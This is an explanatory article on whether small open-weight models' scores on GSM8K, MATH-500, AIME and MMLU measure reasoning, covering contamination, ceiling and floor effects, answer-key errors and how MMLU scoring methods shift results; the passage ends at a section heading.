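# Whether scores on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and MMLU track reasoning ability in small open-weight models

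## The four benchmarks, and what it would mean for a score to track reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a program that writes text by choosing one next word after another, and report the share it gets right. Comparisons of small open-weight models, which have downloadable weights and roughly 12 billion parameters or fewer, often use the same four benchmarks. (The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training.) GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME contain mathematics problems, while MMLU contains mostly knowledge questions, from anatomy to law. People usually read the mathematics scores as a sign of how well a model reasons. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds this habit across the field, with researchers mostly reporting a benchmark result as if it were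 the capability itself. Whether that is fair depends first on what the tests contain.

### GSM8K

OpenAI released GSM8K ("Grade School Math 8K") in 2021. Even the largest language models of the time did badly on problems with several steps, because one early mistake makes the later steps wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wanted problems with simple concepts and very varied wording, so that a model could not solve them with a few memorised templates. Freelancers and workers from a data-labelling company wrote about 8,500 problems, then solved one another's so that the team could fix or drop any with conflicting answers. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. In a final check on a smaller sample, the workers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. At that rate, about 22 of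 the test questions are ambiguous or wrong, so a perfect score would be suspicious.

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues expected a bright middle-school student to solve every one. Here is an invented problem in the same style: "Priya packs 6 boxes with 8 jars of honey each. Three jars break, and she sells the rest at $5 apiece. How much does she take in?" She packs 6 × 8 = 48 jars, has 48 − 3 = 45 left to sell, and takes in 45 × $5 = $225. The model can show its working at any length, but the grader compares only the final number with the correct answer.

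### MATH and MATH-500

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) wanted harder problems that standard school methods do not solve, where the solver has to pick a promising approach and work through several connected steps. They took 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated for difficulty from 1 to 5.

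In an invented problem of middling difficulty, someone picks two different numbers at random from 1 to 6, and the model must find the probability that their product is odd. Three of the 15 possible pairs contain only odd numbers, so the answer is 1/5. The model has to put that answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. As a rough human comparison, six university students tried 20 of the benchmark's problems in an hour without a calculator. The student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

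MATH-500 comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to judge solutions and compared feedback on every step with feedback on the final answer only. They began to run short of training problems, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training set and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for testing. The 500 closely match the full test in their mix of subjects and difficulty levels. They then published the training set with labelled solutions. A model trained on that set has already seen nine tenths of the original MATH test, which is a good reason to report MATH-500 instead of the full test.

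### AIME

Some of MATH's level 5 problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), so the two tests share a type of problem. The AIME is a contest for students and was not designed to rank language models. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of students on the AMC 10 qualifying paper and the top 5% on the AMC 12, and the best scorers go on to the national olympiad. An MAA page on the contest's history dates it to 1983, and an older MAA description gives its purpose as "further challenge and recognition" for students of exceptional ability.

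Students taking the AIME get three hours for 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes grading by program easy and lucky guesses rare. The MAA sets two versions a year, AIME I and AIME II, and a student may take only one. Researchers pool both, which gives 30 questions a year, and they should name the year because the questions change. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) puts the top 1% of human participants at 84.4%.

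A fairly easy AIME problem, invented for this example, would be to find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers whose least common multiple is 360. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, one can take each prime separately and count the pairs of exponents in which the larger equals that prime's exponent in 360. There are 7 such pairs for 2, 5 for 3, and 3 for 5, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

### MMLU

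MMLU is older and has a different aim. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test how much a model had learned from its huge training corpus. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing and graduate school entrance exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. One of the easier questions might be "Which organ secretes insulin?", with the options (A) liver, (B) pancreas, (C) spleen and (D) kidney.

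The paper counts 14,079 test questions, but the copy in common use has 14,042, the number that EvalScope, a widely available testing program, gives in its documentation. A few of those are repeats: AIMS's *MMLU* page, from a Stanford laboratory, counts 13,937 distinct questions. (Some of the official answers are also wrong, a matter for the section on MMLU.)

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%. In their original procedure, the model sees up to five solved examples and then the question, and its answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability. It writes no working. In 2020, the versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters or fewer all scored within a point or so of 25%. These scores are at the floor, meaning so close to zero or to guessing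 that the test cannot reveal a difference between models. Small models have since scored well above 25%.

### The models and the run settings

Every model in these comparisons starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests in a fixed dialogue format. Its chat template is the set of special markers that wrap a question in that format. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought, which is its working, before it answers. Developers mostly use two methods for this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and a program rewards it when the final answer is correct.

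The methods can be applied one after another, so a single model family can supply a series of comparisons. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) describe one such series in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Other groups then applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's model and released DeepScaleR-1.5B, the OpenRS models and others. Each state of a model under comparison is a condition. Common pairs of conditions are a model before and after fine-tuning, the full model and a compressed copy, and, for models that can answer either way, thinking switched on and thinking switched off.

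The harness is the software that poses the questions, collects the outputs and grades them, and whoever runs it has to choose several settings. Temperature and top-p control how much randomness goes into each next word. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word. A top-p of 0.9 limits the choice to the most likely words that together hold 90% of the probability. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices. With randomness on, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, so researchers usually make several attempts and report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over questions and runs. Liquid AI's benchmark page *math 500 latest* specifies five attempts at each MATH-500 problem at temperature 0.6, which gives 2,500 answers for one score. There is no common standard, and in the list of open-weight reasoning models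 that Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled, developers based their AIME 2024 scores on 1 to 64 attempts and capped answers at 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (word pieces).

Small models are often tested on these benchmarks partly because the questions are free and a program can grade the answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card, so a university group or a hobbyist can do the same. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems with checkable answers, and people who train models on mathematics naturally test them on it too. Habit probably explains the rest, because new models are compared with older ones whose developers reported scores on the same tests. *TinyGSM* (2023), which aimed to get a small model past 80% on GSM8K, already called it the gold standard for grade-school mathematics.

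### Four checks

Their project also illustrates the problem. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger OpenAI model, generate word problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as short programs, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. That gain could reflect better reasoning, or only more skill at a narrow kind of word problem.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test, such as an intelligence or personality test, measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for it. *Measuring what Matters* splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning,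 the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match of the final answer. The score comes from the task and the metric, but people use it to make claims about the phenomenon.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the missing piece into a formula: M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only in combination with some assumptions A, and whoever draws the inference has to state the assumptions and find evidence for them. For the inference "a higher score means better reasoning", four assumptions seem to do most of the work, and one can test each of them:

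- The score holds on new problems of equal difficulty.
- It survives changes of numbers and wording.
- Correct answers rest on sound steps.
- It goes with success on other reasoning tasks.

New problems matter because a model's score on the 1,319 GSM8K questions is meant to estimate how often it would be right on all problems of that kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for a good estimate: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, violates the first condition. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, which makes the last condition hard to meet.

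Changing a problem's numbers and wording is an easier check than writing new problems from scratch. If Tomás packs 7 boxes of 9 jars, and again 3 break, he takes in $300, and a model that worked out Priya's total should get his. Researchers call the altered question a perturbed problem. One weakness of this check is that new numbers can change the difficulty. Replacing 360 with 361 in the AIME-style question above makes it almost trivial, because 361 is 19² and the answer drops to 5. AIME numbers are a special case, as Bean and colleagues point out, because the examiners pick them for students without calculators. Another weakness is that a perturbed problem needs the same method as the original, which is why Balunovic and colleagues prefer entirely new contest problems.

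The check on sound steps is needed because all four benchmarks grade only the final answer. In the probability question above, a model could count three odd numbers and 15 pairs and answer 3/15. That answer is correct, but the reasoning is wrong because the model should have counted pairs instead of odd numbers. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged such false positives in 2021, and Lightman and colleagues built much of their project around them. Balunovic and colleagues add the problem of brute-force enumeration, such as listing the 24 divisors of 360 and trying all 576 pairs. This seems a lesser worry because the method is valid, but the problem no longer tests the insight its author had in mind. MMLU with letter scoring provides no working to inspect, so this check cannot be applied there.

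If a score tracks reasoning, models that score well should also do well on other reasoning tasks. A model could pass the other three checks and fail this one, and its score would still accurately measure competence at school and contest mathematics. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established reasoning and language tests struggled with puzzles in invented languages. The puzzles might require a different ability, but the paper considers it more likely that at least some of the established tests measure less than their names suggest. The scores it cites come from tests of common sense and reading, so the result is at most suggestive for GSM8K or the AIME.

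### A score and a difference between scores

The four checks test whether a score measures a model's ability. Someone who wants to know if fine-tuning improved a model has to establish whether a difference in scores between two conditions measures a difference in ability. People often confuse these two questions, but the answer to one may not apply to the other.

Write a score as S = A + b. Here A is the share of fresh problems of the same kind that the model would get right, and b is the bias, everything systematic that pushes the score away from A, such as questions the model has seen or a grader that misreads its answers. For two conditions,

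S₂ − S₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

If two scores have equal biases, the biases cancel in the difference between them. Suppose a model would get 50% of fresh problems right before fine-tuning and 55% after, and that seen questions add 10 points each time. The scores are 60 and 65, both 10 points too high, but the 5-point gain is correct. If the fine-tuning data contained more of the test questions, so that seen questions added 16 points after fine-tuning, the scores would be 60 and 71, and 6 points of the 11-point gain would be false.

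Lightman and colleagues relied on this cancellation. They could not rule out that their models had seen MATH problems in training, but they expected any contamination to affect all the methods alike and leave the comparison mostly intact. This is plausible because, at each scale, a single model wrote all the candidate solutions and the methods differed only in how they picked one. They also tested the methods on science and mathematics exams released after the training data was collected. Step-by-step feedback scored 72.9%, final-answer feedback 63.8%, and a simple majority vote 61.3%, the same order as on MATH. The same argument does not apply to a comparison before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes what the model has seen.

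Biases can also differ when no question has leaked. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their solution-writing model on correct solutions solely to make it lay out its steps in a fixed format, not to teach it new skills. Such training can raise a benchmark score simply because the grader can now find the answer. Saturation instead hides real gains, because scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models.

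A fair comparison of scores requires what psychometricians call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains this as a test measuring the same thing in different groups, and *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies it to two language versions of one test. The same difficulty arises when comparing scores with thinking on and thinking off. On MMLU, a model that must name a letter at once depends heavily on recall, while one that writes a page first can eliminate options and do calculations. Part of the real difference between the two scores therefore comes from a difference in what the test measures.

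The same paper on translation recommends, as a precaution, measuring how large a difference the procedure produces when nothing relevant has changed. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, provides an example. He gave Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, the 30 AIME 2026 questions five times each under each of two settings. In one he explicitly set reasoning effort to high, and in the other he left it at the documented default, which was also high. The model got 139 of 150 attempts right with the explicit setting and 137 with the default.

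## Choosing a benchmark of suitable difficulty

In Moon's test, Sonnet 5 got more than 90% of its attempts right at both settings. This left little room to measure an improvement, since a perfect score would have added only 13 correct answers to the 137 it got with the default setting. Benchmarks show differences best when a model gets a moderate share of the questions right.

Suppose that fine-tuning doubles a model's odds of solving each problem. (Odds compare successes with failures, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 95% chance means 19 to 1.) A score of 50% rises to 66.7%, a score of 95% to 97.4%, and a score of 2% to 3.9%. The same improvement therefore adds 17 points on the first test and about 2 on the others. For small improvements, the gain in points is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions the model gets right. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%,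 and less than 0.05 at 95%. Random error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so it shrinks more slowly than the gain as scores approach 0% or 100%, and the improvement becomes harder to detect.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Zyphra's 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, measured with the same harness and settings. On AIME 2026 the score rose from 68.3% to 89.1%, a gain of 20.8 points. On the February 2026 round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest, it rose from 39.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 32.4 points. The odds of a correct answer rose by about the same factor on both, 3.8 on AIME and 3.9 on HMMT. The gain in points looks smaller on AIME because the model's score there was already closer to 100%.

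Developers use the same principle in training. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo trained a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem several times, and the team gave the most weight to problems it solved about half the time. Before each phase, they also dropped every problem that the model always or never solved.

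Their approach works problem by problem, whereas a test score is an average. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half scores 50%, but a modest improvement would not change its score because none of its results are close to changing. MATH-500 mixes five levels of difficulty, so a model may score near the maximum on level 1 and in the middle of the range on level 5. Reporting the score by level requires no extra testing and can show a difference that the overall score obscures.

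The floor hides differences as thoroughly as saturation does. *LOCKS* (2026) compares ways of saving computation by letting a model consult only a limited number of its earlier tokens at each step. With no limit, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% on MATH-500 and 59.2% on AIME 2026. With a limit of 128 tokens, three versions of the paper's own method scored about 81% and 26%, so the damage looked more than twice as large on AIME. With a limit of 64 tokens, every method scored between 0% and 0.8% on AIME, and the test could no longer tell them apart. MATH-500 still could. There the paper's versions scored 53% to 55%, and four rival methods scored between 0.5% and 11.5%. (All the MATH-500 scores fall on half points, which suggests that the runs used 50 of the 500 questions with four attempts each.)

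### Small models on one harness

Scores from different developers are hard to compare, because each uses its own harness. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, provides a rare set of scores from a single one. Vollmer, working alone, built two reasoning models called Metis-1.6 Praxis (2.9 billion parameters) and Metis-1.6 Logos (10.2 billion), and ran them against 28 open models of similar size. Here are ten of the thirty, in order of their AIME scores (all in %):

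| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.8 | 94.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6 | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 90.6 | 89.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 88.0 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 90.8 | 86.0 | 40.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 92.4 | 85.2 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.2 | 83.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.2 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 94.4 | 78.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.0 | 32.4 | 0.4 |

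Excluding Llama 3.2 3B, the models score within 11 points of each other on GSM8K but are spread over 66 points on AIME. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 3 12B are two questions apart on MATH-500 and 57 points apart on AIME. Gemma 3 has no thinking mode, which probably matters little on most school problems and a great deal on hard contest problems. Gemma 4 E2B even beats Qwen3.5-4B by 2.4 points on MATH-500, but trails it by 32.5 points on AIME. AIME is too hard to be useful for Llama 3.2 3B, which got one answer right in 240 attempts (0.4%). A fine-tuned version could improve a lot before its score moved.

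Vollmer used the same prompts and graders for every model. Each model attempted each contest problem eight times and every other question once. Vollmer first capped answers at 32,768 tokens, then reran any that hit the cap with a higher limit until none was cut off, which removes one common source of unfairness. *Think Twice* does not give the number of questions per test, but it can be inferred from the scores. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.2, which means 500 of the 1,319 questions were used, and MMLU scores differ by multiples of one seventh of a point, which means 700 of 14,042.

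There are also reasons for caution. Vollmer built two of the competitors, and the list used to remove test questions from their training data did not include AIME 2025 or 2026. Vollmer also says that the other models may do better with their developers' recommended settings, which seems to be true. In Zyphra's runs with those settings and 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.5% on AIME 2026, 11 points more than in the table. But Qwen3-4B scored about 5 points less in *LOCKS* than in Vollmer's runs. So the scores in the table could easily be ten points off, but that cannot explain a 57-point gap.

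The strongest small models now have little room to improve on AIME as well. ZAYA1-8B's 89.1% leaves about three problems in 30 unsolved, and VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, which leaves fewer than two. VibeThinker-3B reached 97.1% with a procedure that uses extra computation to assess the claims in its solutions, but that is not a pass@1 score and should not be compared with the others here. Much larger open-weight models have little room to improve either. According to Xu and colleagues, 94.3% matches the performance of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion.

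Benchmarks have saturated quickly. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues considered GSM8K and MATH largely saturated and AIME 2024 nearly so, and they left the well-known Kangaroo contest out of their project because models had already saturated it. A single release can move a model family from near the floor of AIME toward its ceiling. Granite 4.1 8B scored 13.3% on AIME 2026 in Vollmer's runs, while *EdgeRock* (2026) reports an average of 82.2% over the 2024 to 2026 exams for the newer and smaller Granite 4.2 3B, though the harnesses and years differ. AIME still separates small models from one another. In the *EdgeRock* comparison, MiniCPM5-2B averaged 87.8%, Gemma 4 E4B 40.1% and Phi-4-mini-reasoning 38.9%.

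### One model with thinking on and off

The choice of test matters just as much for two conditions of the same model. Vollmer ran both Metis models with thinking on and with thinking off (scores and gains in points):

| Benchmark | Logos off | Logos on | Gain | Praxis off | Praxis on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.6 | 68.0 | 6.4 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 90.6 | 9.6 | 63.6 | 76.8 | 13.2 |
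| MATH-500 | 70.6 | 89.4 | 18.8 | 51.8 | 78.8 | 27.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.7 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 31.3 |

Thinking appears to help Logos a little on MMLU and a great deal on AIME, partly because the two tests leave different amounts of room for improvement. Turning thinking on raises its score by 61 points on AIME and 19 points on MATH-500, but reduces errors by nearly the same proportion on both, 65% and 64%. It reduces errors by 51% on GSM8K and 17% on MMLU.

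Thinking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 29 on AIME, 3.5 on MATH-500, 2.3 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU, so on this scale it does help more with harder mathematics. Longer answers are a plausible reason. On AIME 2025 and 2026 together, the median answer from Logos was 23,400 tokens long with thinking on and 707 with it off, compared with 1,465 and 279 on MMLU. A model that writes dozens of pages on a contest problem has time to try an approach, see it fail and start again, which few MMLU questions require. I see no neutral scale for measuring the effect, so the safest course is to report the scores with and without thinking for every test instead of a single gain.

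Logos scores close to 62% on MMLU in both conditions, about midway between guessing (25%) and a perfect score. Its small gain there is therefore not a ceiling effect, and the true effect on that test is probably small. A ceiling is harder to rule out on GSM8K, so the smaller model, Praxis, is useful there. It starts lower than Logos and gains more on both GSM8K and MATH-500. On AIME, Praxis scores zero with thinking off, so any change to that condition, good or bad, would probably go unnoticed.

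These figures are limited evidence about thinking in general for two reasons. The contest scores with thinking off are all consistent with one attempt per problem, so the 6.7% is probably 2 problems out of 30. Vollmer also made some of the training examples for the thinking-off mode by deleting the reasoning from longer solutions, which left answers that refer to missing work. Vollmer believes this taught the model to guess. A model with better training for short answers might show a smaller gap.

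### Errors in the answer key

The highest score a model can reach by reasoning well is often below 100%. A model that solves a question correctly loses the point if the official answer is wrong, and if a question has two reasonable readings, a good model will sometimes choose the one the answer key doesn't use. GSM8K is the best-studied example of this problem.

*KisMATH* (2025) describes a check of 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems for disagreements between the official answers and those of OpenAI's o3. The check found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong official answers, or 2% in total. In *VeRA* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered all 1,319 test questions once. GPT-5 missed 44 and Gemini missed 38, and 28 of these were the same questions. If the misses had been random, the two models would have shared only one or two. On rewritten variants of every question, both models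 scored 98.6% and shared only 10 misses. Most of the 28 were therefore probably bad questions, which puts the real ceiling of the original test at about 98%.

GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the original questions, and Qwen3.5-4B scored 96.6% on Vollmer's 500 questions. The harnesses differ, and each model had only one attempt per question, but a test on which a 4-billion-parameter model matches GPT-5 no longer measures the difference between them.

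*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) introduced "platinum" benchmarks, which are older tests cleaned so that a perfect score is possible. It estimates that about 5% of GSM8K questions are flawed. It mainly argues that people who call a test saturated tend to blame the remaining errors on the answer key, when some are real model failures. For example, if the highest possible score on a test is 98%, a model that improves from 96% to 97% has halved its real errors, but the gain looks like noise.

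GSM8K-Platinum is the cleaned version of GSM8K. Vollmer ran base models on both, and the percentages fit a cleaned set of 1,209 questions, 110 fewer than the original. Most models scored between half a point and four points higher on the cleaned set. Qwen3.5-9B went from 86.2% to 88.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B from 26.4% to 27.1%. Nanbeige4.2-3B jumped from 69.1% to 79.6%, which means 912 correct answers on the original and 962 on the smaller set. Correcting a few official answers can hardly add 50, so something else probably differed between the two runs, such as how many of the model's answers the grader could read.

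*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that the platinum revision had missed. It used a statistical measure of correlation to pick out 50 suspicious questions, which a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment then reviewed.

A flawed answer key does little harm to most comparisons, because both conditions lose nearly the same number of points. If 5% of the questions are bad, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 9.5. The harm is greater near the top of the scale, where bad questions account for most of the remaining errors, so the cleaned version is clearly the better choice there. On the original version, a score well above what a model would get by answering every question correctly is a warning sign, because a model can only reach it by reproducing wrong official answers.

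### Matching the test to the model

A workable rule is to run the baseline condition on a benchmark first and keep the benchmark if the score is between about 20% and 80%. Within that range, a benchmark has at least 64% of its maximum sensitivity (0.16 against 0.25 in the calculation above). Because of guessing, the equivalent range on MMLU is about 40% to 85%. A baseline in the lower half of the range leaves more room to detect an expected improvement, as from fine-tuning, while the upper half is better for detecting possible harm, as from compression.

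AIME is too hard to distinguish between base models. In Vollmer's base-model runs, nearly every model scored 0% or 3.3% on AIME 2026, where 3.3% is a single problem. The same models' scores varied widely on GSM8K and MATH-500, so those tests are more suitable. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC Early Stage Evaluation for LLM Training Competition* explains that small models are harder to tell apart on benchmarks designed for the largest models because they are weaker. MATH-500 suits most instruction-tuned models that do not write long chains of thought. Llama 3.2 3B scored 32.4% on it, and Granite 4.1 8B scored 78.4%.

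A recent AIME suits most reasoning models of a few billion parameters. It is too easy for the strongest of them, which need a harder benchmark than any of the four, such as HMMT or IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems. ZAYA1-8B scored 71.6% on the February 2026 HMMT and 59.3% on IMO-AnswerBench. VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench.

A benchmark's difficulty has to be weighed against its number of questions. For an improvement that raises the odds of a correct answer equally on every problem, the information in a test is roughly proportional to n × p(1 − p), where n is the number of questions and p is the model's score. One year of AIME at a score of 50% gives 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, while MATH-500 at 90% gives 500 × 0.09 = 45, so MATH-500 is more informative despite being easier. More attempts per problem reduce the randomness in the model's answers but do not make up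 for having only 30 problems. AIME is the better test when the improvement is concentrated on hard problems, as it was when Logos switched thinking on. Combining several years of AIME, as *EdgeRock* does with 2024 to 2026, gives 90 problems, though a model is more likely to have seen the older ones.

When it is unclear where an improvement will show up, it makes sense to report both MATH-500 and a recent AIME. Anyone who wants a single headline number should choose the test after the baseline run and before seeing the second condition's scores. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the test with the largest gap between conditions.

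## What MMLU measures in a small model

GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME require calculation throughout, while MMLU mixes calculation with plain recall. "Which organ secretes insulin?" requires only recall. An invented question in the style of MMLU's professional accounting subject also requires calculation: "A firm buys a machine for $12,000, expects to sell it for $2,000 after five years, and depreciates it in equal yearly amounts. What is the yearly charge?" The options are $1,600, $2,000, $2,400 and $2,800. Answering correctly requires knowing what depreciation is, subtracting and then dividing. Leaving out the resale value gives $2,400. An MMLU score averages 57 subjects, so two models can reach the same score with quite different amounts of knowledge and skill at calculation.

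### Where a chain of thought helps

If a subject needs calculation, a model should do better on it when it can write out its working. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models with two prompts, one asking for the answer immediately and one asking for a chain of thought. It then split the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. As much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from questions with an equals sign in either place, and on the rest the two prompts gave almost identical accuracy. With chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on elementary mathematics. The split is not clean, because it partly depends on what the model wrote.

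NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives results by subject area, which avoids that problem. NVIDIA wrote five worked solutions for each subject and tested two base models of about 30 billion parameters, its own and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, NVIDIA's model gained 12.8 points on science and mathematics, 0.8 on the humanities, 1.1 on the social sciences and 2.5 on the remaining subjects, where professional accounting rose from 64% to 77%. The Qwen model gained 3.0 points on science and mathematics and less than one point in any other area. Overall, the chain of thought raised NVIDIA's model from 78.7% to 84.0% and the Qwen model from 82.4% to 83.2%.

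With a chain of thought, MMLU also measures some reasoning, but only on a minority of the questions, which fits the small gain Logos made when Vollmer turned thinking on. Without one, MMLU scores can understate the ability of a model that calculates well when it writes out the steps.

### What guessing does to low scores

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is S = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (S − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 40% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and a score of 55% to knowing 40%, so the higher-scoring model knows twice as many answers. Guessing also shrinks every change in k by a quarter, so a model that learns the answers to another 10% of the questions gains only 7.5 points.

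A model that can rule out two options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two, so k is only a rough guide to how many facts the model knows. A model that knows nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, so a score well below that almost certainly means the model's answers are not reaching the grader in a readable form.

### Three ways to score the same questions

**Letter probabilities.** In MMLU's original procedure, the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. The model generates no text, so the method is fast and suits base models. However, the model must be able to connect each letter with the option beside it, which is a separate skill from identifying the correct answer.

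In the **cloze** format, the harness shows the question without any options and measures how probable the model finds the full text of each answer. Each extra word multiplies the probability by another number below 1, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so the harness divides the log probability by the answer's length. For example, if a model gives "liver" a log probability of −1.8 and "pancreas" one of −2.4, "liver" has the higher raw score, but the scores per letter are −0.36 and −0.30, so the harness picks "pancreas". Cloze does not require the model to handle answer letters such as A or B, but it is unfair on questions that make little sense without their options, such as "Which of the following" questions.

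With **written answers**, the model responds freely, with or without a chain of thought, and a program looks for the letter it chose. This method is the closest of the three to how people use a model and the only one that lets the model work through the question before answering, but its grading can also fail in the most ways.

Vollmer ran base models with letter probabilities, both with no solved examples and with five, and with cloze. These are seven of the results (in %):

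| Base model | Letters, no examples | Letters, five examples | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.2 | 73.0 | 48.4 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 64.1 | 63.8 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.5 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.9 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.9 | 48.1 | 35.3 |
| Metis-1.6 Praxis | 39.6 | 43.3 | 38.8 |

The choice of method changes Qwen3.5-4B's score by 26 points, more than the gap between it and Llama 3.2 3B. It also changes how models rank. LFM2.5-2.6B leads Gemma 3 4B by 6 points on letters but trails it by 8 on cloze. Qwen3.5-2B beats Llama 3.2 3B by 6.6 points with no examples but loses by 2.7 with five. The Qwen-Llama reversal also appears on MMLU-Redux, the corrected subset of MMLU described below, so faulty questions do not explain it. Examples usually help a little, but all four Qwen3.5 base models that Vollmer tested did worse with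 them, and the reason is unclear.

Praxis scores almost the same on cloze as on letters, while the other six models score 11 to 26 points lower on cloze. It beats Qwen3.5-0.8B on cloze but trails it by 13 points on letters. A plausible explanation is that Praxis has about as much knowledge as the smallest Qwen model but is bad at matching letters to options.

Scores from written answers can be even more misleading. The Praxis base model got 39.6% when scored by the probabilities it gave the answer letters, but only 3.7% when Vollmer asked it to write a short answer and 0.3% when he asked it to think first. Its knowledge was the same in all three tests, so fine-tuning that only taught it to write a readable answer would look like a large gain in knowledge.

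Mixing methods can mislead in the other direction. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 52.9% on letters as a base model, and its instruction-tuned version scored 38.0% on written answers in Vollmer's other set of tests. Because the two scores come from different procedures, the gap cannot show that instruction tuning removed much of the model's knowledge.

Scores also depend on the rule used to find the answer letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) describes a bug in its own harness, which counted a response as correct only if it, or its last line, began with the right letter. A response ending "So the answer is B" would be marked wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, five small instruction-tuned models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7% when they answered directly, but between 9.8% and 19.8% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Changing only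 the grading rule recovered most of the lost accuracy. Comparing thinking on and thinking off with that harness would have wrongly suggested that thinking makes models much worse at science questions.

### Option order, and answering without the question

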